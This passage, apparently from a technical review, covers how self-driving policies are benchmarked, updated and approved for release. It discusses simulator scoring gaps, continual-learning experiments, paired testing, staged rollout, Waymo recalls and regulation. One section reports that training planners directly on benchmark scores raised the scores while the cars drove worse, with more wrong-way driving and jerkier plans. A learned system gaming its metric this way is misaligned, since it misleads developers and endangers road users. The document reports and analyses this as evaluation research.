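For the first drive, the nuPlan score is (5 + 4 + 4 + 0)/16, or 81%, because the collision was not the car's fault. MetaDrive's cost function does not account for fault, so the same drive has a cost five times the limit. On the second drive, nuPlan's direction rule reduces the score to zero, while neither the MetaDrive cost nor the original NAVSIM score includes direction. The NAVSIM figures assume that a four-second plan has the same component scores as the whole drive.

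### Traffic that ignores the car

Replayed traffic can penalise a cautious policy. Suppose a recorded car follows 15 metres behind the test car, both at 10 m/s. The human who drove the test car's route in the recording kept that speed, but the policy slows to 7 m/s because a child is standing near the kerb. The recorded car doesn't slow down, so it hits the test car five seconds later. nuPlan doesn't count this collision against the test car, but MetaDrive's cost function would.

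Replay can also make driving too easy. If a driver in the recording slowed down to let the human merge, the replayed vehicle will slow down again, even if the policy has done nothing to indicate a merge. And if the policy edges forward at a junction to see whether others will give way, they can't respond, because their movements are fixed in advance. Replay therefore can't test how well a policy negotiates with other drivers.

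Reactive traffic solves only part of this problem. nuPlan's reactive vehicles all follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following rule, and Karnchanachari and colleagues warn that this may favour planners that use the same rule. Their own IDM planner scored 73 with replayed traffic and 76 with reactive traffic.

The type of traffic matters more in difficult scenarios. On Test14-hard, a set of harder nuPlan scenarios, PDM-Closed scored 65.1 with replayed traffic and 75.2 with reactive traffic. The planner and the recorded starting situations were the same, so the other vehicles' behaviour accounts for the ten-point gap.

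A recorded human drive can look unsafe when a simulator replays it. When Keswani and Bhattacharyya replayed human drivers' paths through 1,000 Waymo scenarios, the car left the simulated road in 2% of them. Drivers rarely leave the road in ordinary driving, so errors in the map or the simulation probably caused most of these departures.

### Training a policy on its test score

Developers increasingly use benchmark scores as training rewards, which makes any gap in what the scores measure more serious. Zhu and colleagues compared planners before and after such training. For one version of the planner ReCogDrive, the original NAVSIM score rose from 86.3 to 90.5, but the lane-keeping score fell from 86.0 to 80.2 and the planner drove in the wrong direction more often.

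A separate test used 42 constructed pairs of plans that differed in direction but had nearly the same progress, safety and comfort. The wrong-way plans travelled 8.8 metres against traffic on average, yet the mean difference in score was only 0.002 points out of 100.

The simulated controller hid other changes by smoothing the plans. After training on the score, ReCogDrive's average peak planned acceleration rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the simulated car's actual acceleration rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². In closed-loop tests, some gains from training became losses when Zhu and colleagues changed how the simulator carried out the plans.

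Training on the score doesn't always have this effect. A planner called NoRD improved both its score and most of the separate measures of driving quality. It started from a much lower score, 73.8, so it had more ordinary mistakes to correct.

### Four tests that refinement needs

A developer who plans to train broadly and refine later needs to know how the policy handles conditions missing from its training. MetaDrive can reserve generated maps or recorded scenes for testing, and Li and colleagues found that safety also depends on the variety of training maps. Policies trained on few maps had few safety violations on those maps but many on new ones. nuPlan can reserve whole cities. With replayed traffic, a planner trained only in Las Vegas scored 57 there, 49 in Boston, 39 in Pittsburgh and 23 in Singapore, where people drive on the left.

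These tests leave out many operating conditions. nuPlan contains no night driving or heavy rain, because Karnchanachari and colleagues excluded both to protect the quality of their labels. MetaDrive's generated scenes contain no pedestrians or cyclists. CARLA can change the weather and MetaDrive can change tyre friction, so a developer could reserve some of these conditions for testing, but the standard scores don't measure how a policy performs on a surface or in weather it never trained on.

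The second need is a record of harm done during training. MetaDrive's safe-driving task meets it best, because Li and colleagues report the safety cost throughout training. For soft actor-critic with a fixed penalty, this cost peaked just when the policy was learning fastest. Bench2Drive, nuPlan and NAVSIM score only finished policies, so their scores don't show harm during training. In one of Ye and colleagues' NAVSIM experiments, for example, a policy trained directly on the score at first became more aggressive. Its collisions and road departures increased, and its score fell below the starting level before safety began to recover.

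A policy's dependence on a safety filter is harder to detect with any of these suites. Wang's motorway policy had no collisions with its filter but crashed in 29% of scenarios without it. A benchmark that tests only the complete system would miss those crashes. Hybrid planners have the same problem. The winner of the first nuPlan challenge was mostly rule-based, with a learned component that corrected the later part of its plan, so its score of 89.5 is little evidence of how well the learned component would drive alone.

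None of the standard scores measures retention of old skills either, although several benchmarks can be used to measure it. Bench2Drive reports success separately for merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and traffic signs, and these separate scores revealed R2SE's decline in merging. Guan and Li compared the old and new policies on individual nuPlan scenarios and found new failures caused by retraining. A single average can hide such losses. *ContinualDrive* adapts nuPlan to test successive updates.

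### From benchmark scores to roads

Some evidence suggests that benchmark results change little when conditions change slightly. Karnchanachari and colleagues added errors to the positions and sizes of detected road users to imitate live perception, and one planner's score fell only from 67 to 64. But the much larger drop between cities shows that good results in one city may not hold in another, even within the same simulator. Li and colleagues warn that policies trained in MetaDrive may cause accidents in real vehicles.

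The SOAR-Flow experiments allow a limited comparison between simulation and a real vehicle. Of the four methods tested on both platforms, imitation had the lowest rate of safe success in MetaDrive and on the ground vehicle's new bend. The fixed controller tied for first in MetaDrive but came third on the bend. The learned policies were trained separately for each platform, so the comparison shows only whether the ranking of methods carried over and does not test whether a policy trained in simulation would work on a vehicle.

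Even a perfect score on Bench2Drive's 220 routes would be weak evidence of safety on public roads. By the rule of three, the failure rate on the kinds of hazard those routes test could still be as high as 1.4%. Converting that to a crash rate per kilometre requires knowing how often a car meets such hazards in service. If it met one every 100 kilometres and failed 1.4% of the time, it would fail about once every 7,300 kilometres, more than 100 times as often as American drivers have a reported crash.

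## Deciding whether an updated policy may be released

An update meant to repair one fault can change how a car drives anywhere in its operational design domain (ODD), because training on one skill can alter others. Developers therefore can't assume that the car is still safe throughout the ODD after an update. *AI-enabled DevSafeOps for Autonomous Driving Software* (Nouri, 2025) lists change impact analysis, safety argumentation and certification among the challenges of continuous updates.

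Developers can't rely on road mileage to decide whether to release every new version, because collecting enough miles takes too long. Even at Waymo's rate of 50 million miles a quarter, the RAND minimum of 275 million miles would take more than 16 months. Miles driven by the old version count towards the new one only to the extent that the two behave alike. A developer can instead check only whether the new version drives at least as well as the deployed one.

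### Two planners and seven updates

*ContinualDrive* (November 2026) makes this comparison for PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, two networks that plan a car's path from a map and the positions of other road users. Li, Mao and colleagues sorted nuPlan recordings into seven groups, named after scenario types such as following a lead vehicle or waiting for a pedestrian. They trained each planner on the groups in sequence and compared the results with its starting version, which stood in for the deployed policy. They had trained PlanTF's starting version themselves and used the official release of Diffusion Planner.

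The researchers updated each planner in four ways:

- Full fine-tuning changes all the parameters.
- Adapter training freezes the original network and trains small added modules, equal to 1.6% of PlanTF's parameters and 0.6% of Diffusion Planner's.
- Replay trains the same adapters but mixes in 512 stored samples from each earlier group.
- Gradient projection also trains adapters, but removes the part of each change that would most affect earlier groups.

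Li and colleagues ran each combination three times, twice in one order with different random seeds and once in reverse order, for 24 runs in total. The final planners then drove 56 test scenarios of 20 seconds each, once with replayed traffic and once with reactive vehicles. They recorded the nuPlan score and a pass rate. A car passes if it causes no collision, stays on the drivable area, drives in the right direction and makes a minimum amount of progress.

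Comparing the updated policies with the deployed policy on two measures and in two kinds of traffic gives 96 differences, each with a 95% confidence interval. None of the intervals lay entirely above zero, so no update produced a measurable improvement. The table shows the final nuPlan scores out of 100 with replayed traffic, for one run in each order.

| Policy | PlanTF, first order | PlanTF, reverse order | Diffusion Planner, first order | Diffusion Planner, reverse order |
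|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | 52.8 | 52.8 | 82.3 | 82.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 25.8 | 36.4 | 53.8 | 67.9 |
| Adapters | 37.8 | 45.4 | 31.8 | 77.6 |
| Adapters with replay | 45.4 | 48.2 | 82.8 | 78.6 |
| Adapters with projection | 40.6 | 51.0 | 83.2 | 82.1 |

Diffusion Planner had little room to improve, but PlanTF started at 52.8 and still got worse. The updates may have contained too little new data, since 48% of the training samples came from two groups that PlanTF had already trained on.

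### How replay changed the losses

Replay reduced PlanTF's losses but did not eliminate them. For Diffusion Planner, replay made a difference of 51 points in the first order and only one point in the reverse order.

Most of that difference came from a single group of recordings, labelled "stationary". Training on it made the planner drive much worse in the other groups. In the first order this group came last, so without replay the damage remained in the final version. In the reverse order it came first, when there were no earlier groups to replay, and later updates repaired most of the damage with or without replay. When Li and colleagues tried a third order with this group fourth, the planner without replay got much worse at that stage and recovered at the next.

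In a real fleet, each of these stages could be a release. A developer who evaluated only the final version would miss the collapse of an intermediate version that would already have carried passengers.

Training on all seven groups at once, instead of in sequence, also recovered much of the loss. PlanTF with full fine-tuning scored 48.0 instead of 25.8, and Diffusion Planner with adapters scored 82.2 instead of 31.8. Sequential training therefore explains much of the loss, but not why no update helped, since neither planner beat its deployed version even when trained on all the groups at once.

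### Better predictions and worse driving

Li and colleagues also tested every version in open loop, measuring the average distance between its planned positions and those of the human driver. The updated PlanTF beat the deployed version on this measure in 6 of 12 runs, but scored lower in closed loop in all 12. Its closed-loop nuPlan score fell by an average of 13.5 points, with a 95% interval from 4.7 to 22.8.

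With replay in the first order, for example, PlanTF's average error fell from 3.56 metres to 3.03, while its nuPlan score fell from 52.8 to 45.4. A developer who released every version with a lower open-loop error would have released six versions of PlanTF, all with lower closed-loop scores than the version they replaced. The open-loop test did detect all four of Diffusion Planner's collapses.

All of these updates trained the policy offline to imitate recorded human drivers, so they apply to reinforcement learning only by analogy. A policy that learns from the consequences of its own actions may not show the same gap between open-loop and closed-loop results. But it can also lose old skills, as Guan and Li's retrained policy did, and the developer still has to compare it with the deployed version. The recordings are also grouped loosely. In five of the seven groups, fewer than 5% of the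 training samples had the scenario type that the group was named after.

### How many scenarios a comparison needs

Suppose a policy passes 85% of scenarios. A pass rate p measured on n scenarios has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of an 85% pass rate is about 4.5 percentage points with 64 scenarios and 1.3 with 720. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so a test with 64 scenarios can't distinguish a policy that passes 85% from one that passes 77%. If the two policies drive different scenarios, the standard error of the difference is larger, at 6.3 points with 64 scenarios each and 1.9 with 720 each.

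Pairing, in which both policies drive the same scenarios, makes the comparison more precise because scenarios where they get the same result cancel out. If the policies get different results in 5% of scenarios, with about as many gains as losses, the standard error of the difference is √(0.05/n), or 2.8 points with 64 scenarios and 0.8 with 720. The developer needs 2,000 paired scenarios for a one-point decline to equal two standard errors. Without pairing, each policy would have to drive about 10,200.

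ContinualDrive's main test was paired but small. Li and colleagues estimate that a change in nuPlan score had to be about 17 points for PlanTF, or 14 for Diffusion Planner, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The 96 intervals therefore don't rule out small improvements.

A larger test of the eight final versions from the main runs is evidence against such improvements. It had 720 scenarios, 630 of them from the seven training groups. On those 630, all eight versions scored below the deployed policy. Diffusion Planner with replay scored 82.0 and the deployed version 85.1, although the smaller test had found no detectable difference between them. The larger test included the scenarios from the smaller one, and Li and colleagues give no confidence intervals for it.

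### Counting newly failed cases

Li and colleagues compared how PlanTF drove earlier groups just after learning them and at the end of training. Across 12 runs, it had lost 116 passes and gained 117, so a developer who looked only at the change in pass rate would have missed the losses.

The developer can instead count the scenarios that the deployed policy passes and the new one fails. In the first run with full fine-tuning, PlanTF failed 19 scenarios it had previously passed and passed 4 it had previously failed. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about once in 400 tests. With replay, the counts were 9 and 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

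Retraining changes some results even when the method and data are the same. Two versions that differed only in random seed gave different results on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios. A developer therefore needs to know how many scenarios change between seeds before blaming new failures on the update.

The cases also differ in severity. Failing to make enough progress and hitting a pedestrian each count as one failure, so someone has to look at each newly failed case. Even if a policy newly fails none of 720 scenarios, the rule of three only bounds its rate of new failures in such scenarios at about 0.4%. In a fleet that meets 100,000 such scenarios a day, that could still mean about 400 new failures daily.

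### Running the new policy silently

Before the new version controls a car, it can run alongside the old one in what engineers call shadow mode. Both versions receive the same sensor data, but only the old one drives. The computer records what the new one would have done. This exposes the new version to real weather, sensor faults and rare events that a simulator may leave out, without letting it endanger anyone. It can also show whether the new version responds in time on the car's own hardware.

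Silent running is an open-loop test, however, so the recording can't show which situations the new version would get the car into if it were driving. The correction rate is limited in the same way, because a developer can count how often the safety filter would have changed the new version's actions only in situations the old version got the car into.

The recordings are more useful for finding moments when the two versions would act differently. If, in a week of recordings, the new version would have braked at 1,000 moments when the old one did not, the developer can recreate those moments in a simulator and let each version drive from there.

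### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, the developer installs an update on a small part of the fleet and extends it to more cars if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a fleet drives four million miles a week and an update has a fault that appears once in 100,000 miles. If the whole fleet installs the update at once, the fault appears about 40 times in the first week. If 5% of the fleet installs it, those cars drive 200,000 miles and the fault appears about twice. There is an 86% chance that it appears at least once, which would let the developer notice it.

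Staging is much less effective against rare faults. If a fault appears once in ten million miles, the same 5% of the fleet would take 50 weeks on average to encounter it. By then the developer would probably have released the update to every car.

Rollback means reinstalling the previous version when the new one does worse. The developer therefore has to keep the old version working with current maps and hardware. Rolling back also restores any faults the update fixed, and it doesn't help if the old version has the same fault as the new one.

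### How Waymo has changed its software after failures

Waymo's US recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes a fault that a software update introduced in its driverless cars. The cars already had features to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After this change, the software sometimes determined that a car stopped for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The fault came from the interaction between the new prediction method and the existing features, which is the kind of side effect that change impact analysis is meant to find.

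The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known case occurred on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to issue a correction outside the normal release schedule. Waymo validated it and installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles in stages between 5 and 17 November. Returning to an earlier version might have removed the fault sooner, but Waymo chose a new release that contained other improvements in handling stopped school buses.

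Waymo knew of 12 police citations linked to the school bus fault between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, or roughly 1.2 million miles per citation. The 720 scenarios in ContinualDrive's larger test amount to four hours of driving, or about 100 miles at 25 miles per hour. A general test of that size would almost certainly miss the fault. The cars could also have passed ContinualDrive's criteria, which don't include stopping for a school bus. To find the fault before release, a test needs scenarios with stopped school buses and a score that covers whether the car obeys the law on stopping for them.

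The newspaper also reports that Atlanta's public schools had recorded six violations since May, so the August release may not explain all of them.

The correction may not have solved the problem either. In November 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began examining whether it had worked, because most of the reported violations came after Waymo installed it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo's reply that it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026. Validation before release evidently did not establish how the cars would behave around real school buses.

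### Restricting where the cars drive

Waymo responded to two other faults by narrowing its ODD before it had a software repair. On 20 April 2026, an empty car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company used weather controls and map changes the same day to restrict driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. It was still developing the permanent remedy when it filed the report in May.

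The other fault involved freeway construction zones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of events. It began installing new software on 16 June, resumed freeway service from 25 June, and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June.

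Rollback was not an obvious option because both recalls cover software going back to March 2022, so an earlier release from those four years would have had the same faults. A restriction works immediately and doesn't require knowing the cause, but passengers lose a service they were using.

Waymo's freeway problems returned within months. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after a series of incidents in construction zones, and Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, in The Straits Times, reports that the company filed a new recall because its cars might enter a closed freeway lane and continue along it. Waymo had no remedy ready at the time. It filed a second recall the same day, covering intersections where a police officer directs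 traffic, after something briefly hid an officer from one of its cars, which then had a collision.

### Who changes the policy

Waymo issued every remedy in these filings centrally, as new software, new maps or new limits on where the cars could drive. None of the filings describes a car that changed its own policy on the road. They also don't describe how Waymo trains its policy, so it's unclear whether Waymo uses reinforcement learning between releases. The filings cover only Waymo, and other operators may update their policies differently.

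*DriveFoundry* (Xiaomi EV, 2026), a method published by a carmaker, also updates its model offline. It covers production cars in which a human driver must still supervise or be ready to take over. Developers collect the model's failures, correct or add labels that explain what it should have done, and retrain it on these cases together with a sample of earlier data. They then test it again to find remaining problems. Inside the car, the software adjusts only how much computation it uses for each decision.

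If each car learned separately on the road instead, 3,000 cars could soon have 3,000 different policies, and a developer who found a fault in one would learn little about the others. The developer would also have to run the paired tests above on each car's policy, or rely on a safety filter to cover all of them.

### What the rules require of a changed policy

The United States has no federal approval step for a new driving policy. NHTSA told the Atlanta newspaper that it doesn't approve new vehicle systems in advance. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the agency's safety standards, and the agency investigates possible defects afterwards. In a recall, the manufacturer must report the defect and describe the remedy. For the flooded-road fault, NHTSA required Waymo to file an amended report because the first one described no permanent remedy.

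Federal law also prohibits a manufacturer from selling a vehicle with a defect it has reported until it has remedied the defect. In a letter about a 2025 recall, NHTSA reminded Waymo of this rule and required eight quarterly progress reports. But a software recall often comes after the repair. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which the letter answered, dates from May 2025 and covers only software that predates a November 2024 release.

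California also requires its own approvals. Its Department of Motor Vehicles approved a larger ODD for Waymo on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's later request to the state's utilities regulator. That regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (2026), approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan in August 2026. These decisions covered new territory and a new type of vehicle. While the commission's decision was pending, Waymo restricted its ODD for floods and replaced its software after the freeway incidents.

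Countries that apply United Nations vehicle rules require approval of a vehicle type before sale, and UN Regulation No. 156 extends this system to software updates. A manufacturer needs a certified process for managing updates and must assess, before each one, whether it affects anything the authority has approved. If it does, the manufacturer may need to extend the approval or obtain a new one. The vehicle must also be able to restore the previous version, or enter a safe state, if an installation fails. This requirement doesn't cover an update that installs correctly but makes the vehicle drive worse.

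The European Union has applied these update rules to all new vehicles since July 2024. For fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 also requires an assessment of the driving system and the manufacturer's safety management, followed by reports on safety in service. A policy that learned on the road would be hard to assess this way, because its parameters could change again before anyone had finished assessing the last change.
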